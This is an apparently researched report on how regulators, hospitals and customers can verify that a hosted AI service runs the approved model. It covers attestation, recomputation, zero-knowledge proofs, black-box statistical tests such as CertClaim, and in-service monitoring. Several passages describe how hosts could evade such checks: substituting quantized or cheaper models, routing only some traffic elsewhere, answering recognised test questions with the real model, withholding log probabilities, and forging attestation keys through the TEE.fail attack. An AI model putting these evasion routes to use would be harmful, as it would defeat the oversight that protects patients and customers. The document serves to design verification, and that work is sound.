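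Secure hardware no longer slows large models down much. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. With well-configured software, throughput fell by about 1–3%. A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% on four GPUs. Standard software set-ups lost 30–40%, mostly because they send the GPU a great many instructions, each of which has to pass through an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which benefits from low figures, and they did not measure how much attestation itself adds to the overhead. But *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports an overhead below 7% for most requests on the previous generation of NVIDIA chips, so their figures are plausible.

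Most of the cost therefore comes from setting the system up. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that attestation at commercial scale needs suitable hardware, a lot of engineering, and a key-management system that AI services do not yet have.

### Whom attestation requires the regulator to trust

The regulator has to trust the chip manufacturer to protect its signing keys and to write sound firmware. Song (2026) adds in *FlashProve-Next* that the method ties a service to particular GPUs and does not extend to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips. A developer that serves one model on several kinds of chip could then attest only part of its traffic.

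The regulator must also trust whoever has physical access to the servers, which usually means the developer or its cloud supplier. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They extracted signing keys from secure processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000, and used the keys to forge reports. A developer that wanted to cheat could do the same to its own machines. The regulator could reduce the risk by requiring the servers to be in a data centre that somebody else runs, or by sealing them, as some gambling regulators seal slot machines.

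Finally, somebody competent has to read the server program. If the program reports the hash of one set of weights and then loads another, the hardware will still correctly attest that this program is running. If the program is open source, outsiders can look for such tricks, but every new version needs another review.

Even with honest hardware, a component can fall outside the measurement:

- The server may fetch its system prompt from a database after start-up. The program has to hash the prompt each time it uses it, not only once.
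- A filter may run on another machine. That machine then needs its own report, or an attested answer may reach the user unfiltered.
- For another company's tool, such as the drug database, the attested program can record what the tool returned but not which version produced it.
- The router that distributes requests usually sits in front of the attested machines and can send some users elsewhere.

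The last of these is the most serious, because a developer could attest ten servers and send most patients' queries to a hundred others. Every signature from the ten would still be valid. An inspector's checks cover only the answers the inspector receives, so the hospital's own software has to check the signature on every answer and reject answers without one.

Some AI systems run on customers' devices, where a single check at start-up would miss any later tampering. *AttestLLM* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly checks a few selected layers of the model while it runs. Checking more often catches tampering sooner but slows the device down more. A carmaker could use something similar to check a driving model, instead of relying on the software identifier that the car reports.

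### Recomputing a sample of answers

A checker who doesn't want to rely on secure hardware for every answer can recompute a sample of the calculations. For this, the developer logs enough intermediate results to identify which model it used.

However, even without tampering, two runs of the same model rarely produce identical numbers, because computers round after each step and GPUs add numbers in varying orders. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Starting at 256 and adding 1 twice therefore gives 256, while adding the two 1s together first and then adding 256 gives 258. A model performs billions of additions, so comparing ordinary hashes of its intermediate results would constantly raise false alarms.

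TOPLOC, a method published in 2025, uses a fingerprint that tolerates small differences. While the model writes, the developer takes its *activations*, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. For every 32 tokens (pieces of text), it picks the 128 largest values from the final layer and notes their positions. It then stores a polynomial $P$ that passes through them, so that

$$P(i_j) \equiv v_j \pmod m$$

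for each position $i_j$ and value $v_j$, where $m$ is a fixed number. The polynomial takes up about 258 bytes. The checker feeds the prompt and the finished answer through the approved model, finds its own largest values and evaluates $P$ at their positions. If the developer used the same model, nearly all the values agree apart from small rounding errors. A different model has its largest values at other positions, where $P$ gives essentially random numbers. The checker can process the whole answer at once, so checking is much faster than writing it.

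According to Zhou and colleagues, TOPLOC can detect changes to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision. But the checker needs the weights and the full prompt, which Song notes customers of a closed model never have. An approval authority could obtain them, but it would be more realistic for the authority to run the check on a computer at the developer's premises, with the approved weights under seal.

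AFTune keeps the weights away from the checker altogether. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, divide the model's layers into blocks. For each answer the developer stores the activations at the edges of every block and sends the client their hashes, which prevents it from altering them later. Only then does the client choose which blocks to check. Secure hardware at the developer's site loads the weights of one block, repeats its calculation and compares the result $\hat{y}$ with the stored result $y$. The block passes if

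$$\frac{\lVert \hat{y} - y \rVert}{\lVert y \rVert} \le \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the error that rounding could explain. The service itself runs on ordinary GPUs, and the secure hardware never has to hold the whole model.

Setting $\tau$ is difficult. Jin and colleagues found that errors in bfloat16 were so large that a developer could hide a deliberate manipulation among them. The errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller with 32-bit numbers, and they recommend at least that precision for checking answers. A service that normally stores its weights at 16 bits would need twice the memory to store them at 32 bits. Its precision would also change, so the authority should approve the 32-bit version. Jin and colleagues add that a developer would struggle to calculate such a manipulation in the time a user is willing to wait, but they treat this as a practical obstacle, not a guarantee.

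The logging slowed down the training of models with 8 and 14 billion parameters by 11–36%. Training requires more records than answering does, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much logging would slow down a chatbot.

The number of checks needed depends on how the developer might cheat. Suppose the developer sends one answer in twenty to a cheaper model. Every block's computation is wrong for those answers, so the chance of missing them all in $n$ randomly chosen answers is $0.95^n$, which falls below 5% at 59 answers. Now suppose the developer changes the weights in one of eight blocks, but for every answer. If the inspector checks one random block per answer, the chance of missing the change is $(7/8)^n$, which falls below 5% at 23 answers. As with release records, the log must be complete and the developer must not be able to predict the inspector's choices.

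### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can let a developer show a checker that it did a calculation correctly, without revealing the secret numbers involved, such as the model's weights. The checker also doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer.

The developer first publishes a *commitment* to the weights, a short code that fixes them, much as a hash does, but in a form that allows later proofs about them. After producing an answer, it proves that the committed weights lead from the prompt to that answer. The trick is to check an enormous calculation at random points instead of repeating it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). To check that $C = AB$ for matrices with $n$ rows and columns, the checker can pick a random column of numbers $r$ and test whether

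$$A(Br) = Cr.$$

This takes about $3n^2$ multiplications instead of $n^3$, roughly 1,400 times fewer for $n = 4{,}096$. With arithmetic modulo a prime $p$, a wrong $C$ passes the test with probability at most $1/p$.

zkLLM, published in 2024, uses a more elaborate protocol called *sumcheck*, which applies the same idea of random checking without showing the checker the matrices. It handles steps other than multiplication and addition with lookup tables, by proving that each pair of input and output appears in a table of correct pairs. It could prove models of up to 13 billion parameters in under fifteen minutes per inference. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) ran it on a 7-billion-parameter model and measured 388 seconds to make a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. The same paper proposes a much faster method that opens only a sample of the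 calculation. Its log takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit, but each proof reveals the sampled weights.

The overhead of proving inference has fallen a long way since zkLLM. On 2 November, *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced FlashProve, which works on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives figures of about 110 tokens per second on one GPU, 18.8 megabytes for the proof of a 1,024-token request, and 17 seconds to check it. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and is done once per model, so there would be enough time for it even with daily retraining. Each proof takes about 72 times as much GPU time as serving the request normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load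 tested.

FlashProve hides the weights, but Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that its default setting checks only one token of an answer, the model's most likely next one. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. Neither setting covers *sampling*, the random choice among likely tokens that most chatbots make, and a reply that the developer cut short would still pass the check. A cheaper model will often choose the same next token as the approved model, so an authority should insist on the setting that checks the whole reply.

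Solberg's own system, Sable, proves every token of a reply, as well as the random choices and the rule for stopping. Proving 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU, 41 to 50 times as long as producing them, and costs about 6 cents. But Sable is not zero-knowledge, so each proof leaks a little about the weights, and after about 20,000 proofs somebody could work them out. It therefore suits open models, or an auditor who is allowed to see the weights anyway.

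Both systems also produce proofs about a slightly different model from the one a developer would normally serve. They replace the usual rounded arithmetic with whole numbers, so that only one result is correct. Sable's whole-number version chooses the same next token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions, and FlashProve's does so at 91–93%. Sable's scores on two standard tests stay within 1.7 percentage points of the original's. If the authority approved the 16-bit triage assistant, a proof about the whole-number version would concern a system that nobody had tested on patients. The developer would have to submit the whole-number version for approval and then serve it.

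Song's FlashProve-Next is meant to avoid this by proving the ordinary arithmetic, with an allowance for rounding at each step. Its commitment covers hidden prompts, numerical formats and the sampling rule as well as the weights. To reduce the computation needed, it checks only a random sample of the calculation. At the default setting, a developer could skip just under half of the computation for every answer without failing the check. Lowering that limit to a tenth makes a proof take 6.6 times as much computation. Song has produced full proofs only for small models, and one for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds of GPU time. The design is promising for approvals because it covers the prompt, but it is still far from able to handle a large chatbot.

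### Comparing the methods

| Method | Extra cost | Are the weights kept secret from the checker? | Largest model tested | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash check on site | Minutes per server | Yes, if the inspector sees only hashes | Any size | Every file on the manifest, on the servers inspected |
| Attestation | 1–3% if well configured | Yes | 397 billion parameters | Whatever the server program hashes |
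| TOPLOC | Small log; checker reruns the answer | No | At least 8 billion | Weights, precision and prompt |
| AFTune | 11–36% in training | Yes | 14 billion | The model's calculation |
| FlashProve | 72–94 times the GPU time | Yes | 400 billion | The model's calculation, without sampling |
| Sable | 41–50 times the serving time | Not over many proofs | 32 billion | Calculation, sampling and stopping rule |
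| FlashProve-Next | 450 seconds per proof for a tiny model | Yes, by design | 4 billion | Calculation, hidden prompts and sampling |

The overheads in the table are not directly comparable, because attestation applies to every answer, while an inspector can ask for proofs of just a few. Proving 59 answers with FlashProve would take about as much GPU time as serving 4,200 to 5,500 answers without proofs. A popular service handles that many in minutes, so the 72-fold overhead rules out proving every answer but not a monthly inspection. As with AFTune, the developer must have logged all its answers before the inspector chooses which ones to check.

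The coverage column matters more for an approval. A mathematical proof gives the strongest evidence about the weights, but a proof that treats the prompt as private to the developer would not detect the change to "severe chest pain". Filters are even harder to cover, and FlashProve-Next leaves out those that are separate models unless the developer makes a separate commitment for each one. Attestation gives weaker evidence because it depends on the chip manufacturer and the physical security of the servers, but it can cover the prompt, filters and settings as well as the weights. If nobody checks the answer, none of the methods can detect that the router sent a request to a system other than the approved one.

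For a service that changes every week, attestation is also the easiest method to keep up to date. The hash changes automatically with each release, and the regulator only has to decide whether to add the new one to its list. I would use attestation for every answer and recomputation for a small random sample, since a developer that forged its hardware reports would still have to produce activations that match the approved weights. The recomputation should run on the authority's own sealed machine, because AFTune's secure hardware would have the same weakness that recomputation is meant to guard against.

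All of these methods need the developer's consent. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 defences for hosted models and found 20 that customers could adopt without the provider's help. None of the 20 were cryptographic or hardware methods. An authority can make attestation a condition of approval, but no authority has to approve a general-purpose chatbot, so its users depend on the developer to offer attestation.

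## Testing the running system from outside

A *black-box test* uses only the questions sent to a service and the answers it returns, so anyone who can use the service, such as a hospital, a researcher or an authority, can run one without the developer's help or access to the servers. The evidence is weaker than a signed hardware report because different systems can give the same answer, and a system's answers can vary when a question is repeated. The tester therefore has to collect many answers and judge whether the approved version could plausibly have produced them.

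### Comparing two sets of answers

The tester has a *reference sample* of answers from the approved version and a second sample from the running service. If $P$ is the approved version's probability distribution over answers and $Q$ is the running service's, the tester uses the two samples to test whether $P = Q$. Statisticians call this a two-sample problem.

The tester chooses a *false-alarm rate*, usually 5%, which is how often the test may report a change when the system is unchanged. The test's *power*, which is how often it detects a real change, depends on the number of answers, the size of the change and the questions asked.

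A common measure of the gap between two distributions is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). It needs a rule $k$ that scores how similar two answers are. If $y$ and $y'$ are independent answers from the approved version, and $z$ and $z'$ are independent answers from the running one, then

$$\text{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)].$$

The first two terms measure how similar each system's answers are to one another, and the last measures how similar one system's answers are to the other's. If the systems are the same, the terms cancel. Some authors call the square root of this quantity the MMD.

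*AgentProv* (2026), a test based on which tools an AI agent chooses, uses the simplest rule, which scores 1 if two answers are the same and 0 otherwise. The MMD is then the sum of the squared differences between the answer frequencies. Suppose a tester asks the triage assistant many times about a patient with a mild ache in the chest, and somebody has changed "chest pain" to "severe chest pain" in the prompt:

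| Answer | Approved version | Running version | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency team | 90% | 60% | 0.09 |
| Nurse within the hour | 10% | 20% | 0.01 |
| Waiting room | 0% | 20% | 0.04 |

The MMD is 0.14, but chance also produces differences. Two batches of ten answers from the approved version alone would have squared differences that add up to 0.036 on average. To allow for this, the tester can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the MMD, perhaps a thousand times. The *p-value* is the share of these splits with an MMD at least as large as the original. If it is below 5%, the tester reports a change.

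The same tester could ask about sprained ankles for a month and find nothing, because the edit affects only patients with chest pain.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to longer texts. They asked each model to continue 25 random Wikipedia snippets in five languages for up to 50 tokens, and measured the similarity of two continuations by counting the positions where their tokens matched. With an average of ten samples per prompt, or 250 in all, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five open models, at a 5% false-alarm rate. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

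The test also detected further training more than half the time when that training was a single pass through 1,000 examples. It worked even when the model was trained on computer code and tested with Wikipedia text. A tester looking for retrained weights therefore doesn't have to guess what the developer trained on, whereas a small prompt edit may be detectable only by asking about the subject it mentions.

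In summer 2024, Gao, Liang and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (addresses at which a host serves a model) from nine companies that offered Meta's open Llama models. They flagged the 11 endpoints whose answers matched neither the 16-bit nor the 32-bit version of Meta's weights. One version served by Perplexity differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model, did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper declares a conflict of interest because Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts that passed every test.

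A flagged endpoint isn't necessarily worse. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the MMD and accuracy on a coding benchmark. Some pairs of endpoints had a large MMD because they failed the same tasks in different ways. An authority that gets an alarm still has to find out whether the change does any harm.

### Log probabilities and ranks

A model calculates a probability for every possible token before picking one. Some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called *log probabilities*. These carry much more information than the chosen token alone, because a slight change to the weights can shift the probabilities without changing the answer.

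Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one token in return. The values fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model, so they average several responses. If $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the two samples, and $m$ is the number of tokens, the test statistic is

$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |\bar a_i - \bar b_i|.$$

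One study compared three methods on 290 altered versions of five open models, some changed by only one training step. It measured each method by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
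| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Model Equality Testing did worse here than in its own paper, largely because many of these changes were much smaller. The benchmark covered further training, random noise and deleted weights, but no prompt edits, so the results don't show how well any of the methods would detect the change to "severe chest pain".

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open models. They had no independent record to check these against. When they asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details. Chauvin and colleagues found no change in any of OpenAI's 19 endpoints. One of these was *gpt-4o-2024-08-06*, the snapshot for which Ristea and Mavroudis collected 129 server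 fingerprints the following spring. The two studies covered different periods, but the result fits the view that many new fingerprints reflect changes to servers rather than weights.

Either new weights or new serving software can trigger an alarm with this method, and the alarm doesn't show what changed. The larger obstacle is access. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI also began refusing requests made through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models, which makes each test more expensive. An authority could make log probabilities a condition of approval. Developers have a reason to object, since researchers have used log probabilities to recover parts of secret models. But if only inspectors received them, the developer could easily recognise an inspector's requests.

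A tester who has a copy of the approved weights can also learn a lot from ordinary text. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes sending each question to the service only once. According to the summary in *DiFR* (2025), the tester typically generates 100 answers to the same question from a local copy, then ranks the service's answer among them by its probability under that copy. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land at any rank. If the service runs a cheaper model, its answers will tend to cluster at some ranks, for instance among the least probable. Sending each question once makes the test harder to spot, but the test requires the weights, and its inventors did not try it against a developer who knew the method in full.

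*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) compares ways of detecting substituted models and describes four ways a host could make substitution harder to detect. The host could use a quantized copy of the real model, send only some requests to the substitute, send benchmark questions to the real model, or disclose less information, for example by withholding log probabilities. Withholding them defeats the most sensitive of these detection methods at no expense to the host.

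### Knowledge boundary fingerprinting

Models tend to agree on well-known facts and answer inconsistently about very obscure ones. In between are facts on which a model gives the same answer every time, often a wrong one, while other models answer differently. A question of this kind might ask what year a minor railway station opened. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the answers to such questions as a fingerprint.

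The tester asks the reference model to propose such facts, then asks about each one again with different wording and settings, and keeps only those with consistent answers. The tester then asks another round of questions to measure how often the model's answers still differ from the recorded ones. Fang and colleagues take a cautious upper estimate of that rate, $p_0$, and test whether the service's answers differ from the record more often. If $p_0$ is 15% and the service gives 100 usable answers, 22 or more mismatches count as evidence of a different model.

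In a test on 16 commercial endpoints, this method detected all 155 substitutions in which the substitute was cheaper than the claimed model or in the same price tier. None of the 16 unchanged endpoints caused a false alarm, although a sample that small is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 17%. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67. Of 28 endpoints tested on six platforms that resell access to models, 7 gave answers inconsistent with the advertised model.

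The method suits a customer who suspects a reseller of passing off a cheap model as an expensive one. It is less useful for detecting a developer's own updates, because further training can change how a model behaves while leaving most of its memorised facts unchanged. A later comparison in *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found it no better than guessing at recognising retrained versions of the claimed model.

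### CertClaim and permitted changes

All of these tests can flag a violation when the developer has done nothing wrong. For example, an approval might let the developer turn a model's step-by-step reasoning on or off. If the reference answers were collected with reasoning on, turning it off will look like a switch to a new model.

Lu and colleagues demonstrated the problem with *coding agents*, AI systems that read, edit and run code for programmers. The company that provides the agent controls the system prompt, reasoning mode and other settings, and may have good reasons to change them. The researchers ran six existing tests on Qwen3.5-27B, an open Chinese model, in nine legitimate configurations. Every test wrongly flagged at least one configuration. Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test did so in every audit with reasoning switched off. KBF handled the kinds of change its designers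 had planned for but wrongly flagged one reasoning setting in 67.5% of audits.

Collecting more answers makes false accusations more likely, because a permitted change is a real difference that a test with enough data will eventually detect. When Lu and colleagues compared their own evidence with only the default configuration, quadrupling the testing raised the average false-accusation rate on open models from 23.7% to 37.0%.

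Zhou and colleagues' definition of *service integrity* tolerates small differences, requiring only that the service's answers stay within a distance $\epsilon$ of the contracted model's. Such a tolerance can miss forbidden changes, because some permitted changes alter an agent's behaviour more than forbidden ones do. On Lu and colleagues' scale, three permitted configurations were 4.6 to 13.5 units from the default, while three altered versions of the weights were only 1.7 to 3.1 units away. A test with a tolerance wide enough to accept every permitted configuration caught none of those three altered versions.

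CertClaim instead compares the service with each permitted configuration separately. It has three steps.

The tester lists every permitted configuration, then runs the claimed model in each one and measures the results. Lu and colleagues listed six to nine configurations per model. These varied the sampling settings, reasoning, system prompt and added context, and for open models they also included 8-bit precision.

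**The tester collects several kinds of evidence.** The tester gives the running agent pairs of coding tasks, and the two tasks in each pair differ in one respect. In one pair, for example, only one task includes a temporary failure that the agent has to recover from. The tester records how the agent works, such as how often it edits files and runs tests. The tester also asks separate questions that reveal more about the weights. These include rank-based questions for open models and KBF's factual questions.

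**Combine the evidence within each configuration.** For each configuration $g$, the tester has one p-value for the agent's behaviour and one for each set of separate questions. If there are $n$ of these p-values, $q_1$ to $q_n$, the combined value is the smallest of them multiplied by $n$:

$$p_g = n \times \min_{j} q_j,$$

or 1 if the result is larger than 1. Multiplying by $n$ compensates for having several chances to find something suspicious. The test rejects the developer's claim only if $p_g$ is at most 5% for every configuration on the list. An honest developer is using one of them, and the test wrongly rejects that one at most 5% of the time, so it can't wrongly reject the whole list more often than that.

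The order of combination matters. Suppose the developer secretly serves a compressed model, and two configurations are permitted:

| Evidence | p-value, reasoning on | p-value, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| How the agent works | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| Separate questions | 0.002 | 0.40 |
| Combined | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The agent's behaviour fits a permitted configuration with reasoning on, while its answers to the separate questions fit one with reasoning off. No single permitted configuration explains both, so CertClaim rejects the claim.

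Lu and colleagues tested claims about eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in 18 combinations of model, agent software and task set. CertClaim's average AUC was 0.992, while none of the six existing tests averaged above 0.77. The table shows results for two of the models on one task set.

| Test | False accusations, Qwen3.5-27B | Substitutes detected | False accusations, GPT-5.4 | Substitutes detected |
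|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 22.2% | 40.0% | 61.1% | 100% |
| Rank-based test | 70.4% | 97.5% | Needs the weights | Needs the weights |
| KBF | 18.6% | 52.5% | 0% | 69.4% |
| CertClaim | 1.4% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The comparison favours CertClaim somewhat, because most of the older tests were designed for customers who control the prompt and settings. Lu and colleagues also count a test as valid if its false-accusation rate is statistically compatible with 5%. CertClaim met that standard in all 18 combinations, although its observed rate ranged from 0% to 7.1%. The highest rate, 6 false accusations in 84 audits, could easily be due to chance.

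CertClaim missed some close relatives of the approved model. When Lu and colleagues blended the weights of Devstral, a coding model from Mistral, with up to 25% of its predecessor's, the test usually failed to detect the change. Better test design can't fully solve this, because the researchers also prove that no test with a guaranteed false-accusation rate can reliably detect a system that behaves almost exactly like a permitted one. Each configuration added to the permitted list can make detection harder, so an authority has a reason to keep the list short.

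The test is also weaker if the developer recognises the separate questions. When the real model answered half of the rank-based questions, detection of a 4-bit version of Qwen3.5-27B fell from 100% to 15%.

For an approval authority, the most important gap is that Lu and colleagues measured only whether the claimed *model* was running. They tried a few harmless settings that were not on the list, such as a higher temperature, but left these out of all their results. It is therefore unclear how well CertClaim would catch a developer that kept the approved weights but made a forbidden change to the prompt. Coding tasks would certainly be a poor way to detect the word "severe" in a triage prompt. An authority would have to write pairs of medical cases, for example one with mild chest pain and one with severe chest pain, and measure the approved assistant's answers to them.

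Each new version would also require repeating the measurements. Each batch in the study consisted of six agent sessions, and each configuration needed between 4 and 16 batches, so nine configurations take between 216 and 864 sessions. That is manageable for monthly releases, and a developer could automate it for weekly ones, but daily releases would require running that many sessions every day.

### False alarms from daily tests

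A false-alarm rate of 5% sounds low until somebody runs the test every day. In a year without any changes, the expected number of false alarms is

$$365 \times 0.05 = 18.25,$$

or about one every three weeks. An authority that monitored 100 services would get five a day. Staff would soon stop investigating them, or the developer would have a good argument for ignoring them.

One solution is to repeat the test with new questions after each alarm and act only if the second test agrees. If the two tests are independent, the false-alarm rate falls to $0.05^2 = 0.25\%$, or about one a year. However, a test that detects a given change 77.4% of the time will detect it twice in a row only 60% of the time. This mainly delays detection of a persistent change by a day or two, but a change that lasts a weekend could go undetected. Repetition also doesn't help if the reference is wrong. If a permitted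 configuration is missing from the list, the second test will probably raise the same false alarm as the first.

Lu and colleagues describe another solution, which keeps a running score across all the tests. If $p_r$ is the p-value from test $r$, and $\kappa$ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance, the score after $t$ tests is

$$E_t = \prod_{r=1}^{t} \kappa\, p_r^{\kappa - 1}.$$

The authority raises an alarm when the score reaches 20, which keeps the chance of ever accusing an honest developer to at most 5%, however many years the testing continues. With $\kappa = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the score by 5, so two such days in a row take it from 1 to 25 and raise the alarm. Unremarkable days reduce the score. Thirty of them would typically take it from 1 to about 0.003, and the authority would then need six days with a p-value of 0.01 to raise the alarm. The authority can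 limit this delay by starting a new score at each release, but each new score carries a separate 5% risk of a false accusation.

### When only some requests go to another model

A developer can also send a small share of requests to a different model, perhaps to save money at busy times or to try out an update. If 1% of requests go to the other model at random, the chance that $n$ requests all miss it is $0.99^n$. This first falls below 5% at $n = 299$, so a tester needs 299 requests for a 95% chance of reaching the other model at least once.

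A tester who reaches the other model may still fail to detect it, because perhaps three of the 299 answers came from that model and nothing marks them. Suppose the tester uses factual questions on which the approved model contradicts its recorded answers 10% of the time and the other model contradicts them 40% of the time. Diverting 1% of requests to the other model then raises the overall rate from 10% to only 10.3%. The table shows roughly how many questions the tester needs for a 95% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

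| Share sent to the other model | Requests to reach it once | Questions to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 19 |
| 50% | 5 | 65 |
| 15% | 19 | 570 |
| 1% | 299 | 110,000 |

When only a small share of requests goes to a substitute model, detecting a share one-tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many questions. Published results follow the same pattern. In simulations, Fang and colleagues detected substitution 95% of the time when it affected 15% of requests. In Lu and colleagues' study, one round of CertClaim detected 88% to 100% of services that diverted half of their traffic, depending on the model. The hardest case was a service that sent 30% of the calls for GPT-5.6 Sol to the cheaper GPT-5.4 Mini. CertClaim detected it only half the time, even with four times as much testing.

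These calculations assume that the developer diverts requests at random. On 29 April 2025, OpenAI was restoring the earlier GPT-4o for free users before paying ones, so a tester with only a free account could have sent a million requests without reaching the version that paying users still had. Testers need accounts of different types and in different regions. Even that won't help if the service detects testers' requests and handles them differently.

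Diverting even a small share of questions to an unapproved version may still matter. If a hospital's triage assistant receives questions from 10,000 patients a day, diverting 1% affects 100 of them. Black-box testing is a poor way to protect those patients, and the hospital would do better to require a signed hardware report with every answer.

### Where the reference answers come from

Anyone with enough computing power can download an open model's weights and generate reference answers. Someone testing a reseller can use the developer's official service as the reference, as Fang and colleagues did. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also builds a reference fingerprint for each claimed model, and its main benchmark covers 16 models from ten families. But someone checking the developer itself cannot rely on its live service to show what the approved version would have produced.

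Lu and colleagues reached the five closed models in their study through a commercial gateway and had to accept its labels for which model was which. They point out that model names can be misleading. DeepSeek, for example, temporarily directed requests for *deepseek-v4-flash* to the newer V4.1-Flash.

A customer with no outside reference can compare today's answers with last month's. This detects change, but it can't show that last month's version was the approved one. Comparing only neighbouring periods, as Chauvin and colleagues did, could also miss a series of changes each too small to trigger an alarm. An approval authority can obtain a better reference in three ways.

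The authority can **record answers at approval** by putting a large set of questions to the approved version many times and keeping both the questions and the answers secret. This is the cheapest option, and the weights never leave the developer. But the supply of answers is limited, because a developer that has seen a question can prepare for it. A daily test on the scale of Model Equality Testing would use $250 \times 365 = 91{,}250$ reference answers a year if the authority never reused one. The authority also can't go back for answers to questions it didn't think of. If doctors later reported odd advice about migraines, recorded answers about chest pain wouldn't help.

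The authority can **require the developer to deposit the weights**, together with the prompt, filters and settings. It can then put any question to the approved version at any time, and can use the rank-based test. But it has to buy suitable hardware, guard a file that may be worth billions of dollars, and run the model in the same way as the developer. Lu and colleagues found that their rank-based questions gave unreliable results for one configuration because they had generated many reference answers in parallel from a single request, while the audit requested one at a time. Generating the reference answers one at a time fixed the problem.

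Finally, the authority can **require a sealed reference endpoint**, a small copy of the approved system that the developer hosts but cannot alter. Attestation can confirm what the endpoint has loaded. The authority sends the same new questions to the endpoint and the public service, then compares the answers. Both must use the same dated collection of documents, or every revision of the hospital's guidelines will look like a change to the assistant. The developer has to keep some hardware running for as long as the approval lasts, but the weights stay on its premises and the authority can keep testing with new questions.

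For a frequently updated service, the sealed endpoint is usually the best of the three. The developer can add each newly approved version to it automatically, and it can supply the fresh reference answers that the running score described by Lu and colleagues needs for every test. Recorded answers are a sensible backup, because they would reveal whether somebody had tampered with the endpoint.

### Terms of service that restrict testing

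A tester may lack permission under the provider's terms of service. Abraham and Bucknall read the terms of nine developers and found that six restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Cohere's terms prohibit it explicitly. Those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their services for competing products, and a developer could apply such a clause to benchmarking. Together AI, which hosts models, also prohibits benchmarking, although its endpoints passed all of Gao and colleagues' tests.

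Developers do enforce these clauses. In July 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its models under a competing-product clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case doesn't show that Anthropic would treat a university or a hospital the same way. But a researcher who depends on access to a model for other work may not want to risk losing it.

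Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour that would protect people who benchmark AI services in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial motive and notify the developer within a fixed period.

Testers should notify the developer only after the test, because a developer with advance notice could watch for their requests. They should also be free to keep their questions secret until they have finished using them. Banning testers with commercial motives would exclude paid auditors and perhaps a private hospital that wants to check its own supplier, so it would be better to exclude only those who use the results to build a competing model.

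Even without a safe harbour, an approval authority can make unannounced testing a condition of approval, including testing through accounts that the developer cannot link to the authority. Hospitals and other large customers can negotiate the same right in their contracts. A change in the law would most help independent researchers testing general-purpose chatbots, which need no approval.

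## Monitoring performance and incidents in service

A hospital can run exactly the version that an authority approved and still get worse results from it over time. For example, an AI device that flags strokes on brain scans might have found 92% of them in the tests before approval (a sensitivity of 92%). If the hospital later bought new scanners whose images looked slightly different, the device might start to miss more strokes. Its hashes would still match the manifest, because the developer had changed nothing.

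The device can also change while its measured performance stays the same. Suppose the developer replaces its 16-bit weights with 8-bit ones without telling anyone, and it still finds 92% of strokes. No patient seems to be worse off, but the hospital is no longer using the approved device. Nobody knows how the new weights handle cases too rare to affect the average.

| What happened | Manifest or attestation | Black-box comparison with the approved version | Results on current patients |
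|---|---|---|---|
| Same device, new scanners | Match | No change | Worse |
| New weights, same sensitivity | Mismatch | Change, if the answers shift enough | No change |
| New weights, lower sensitivity | Mismatch | Change, if the answers shift enough | Worse |

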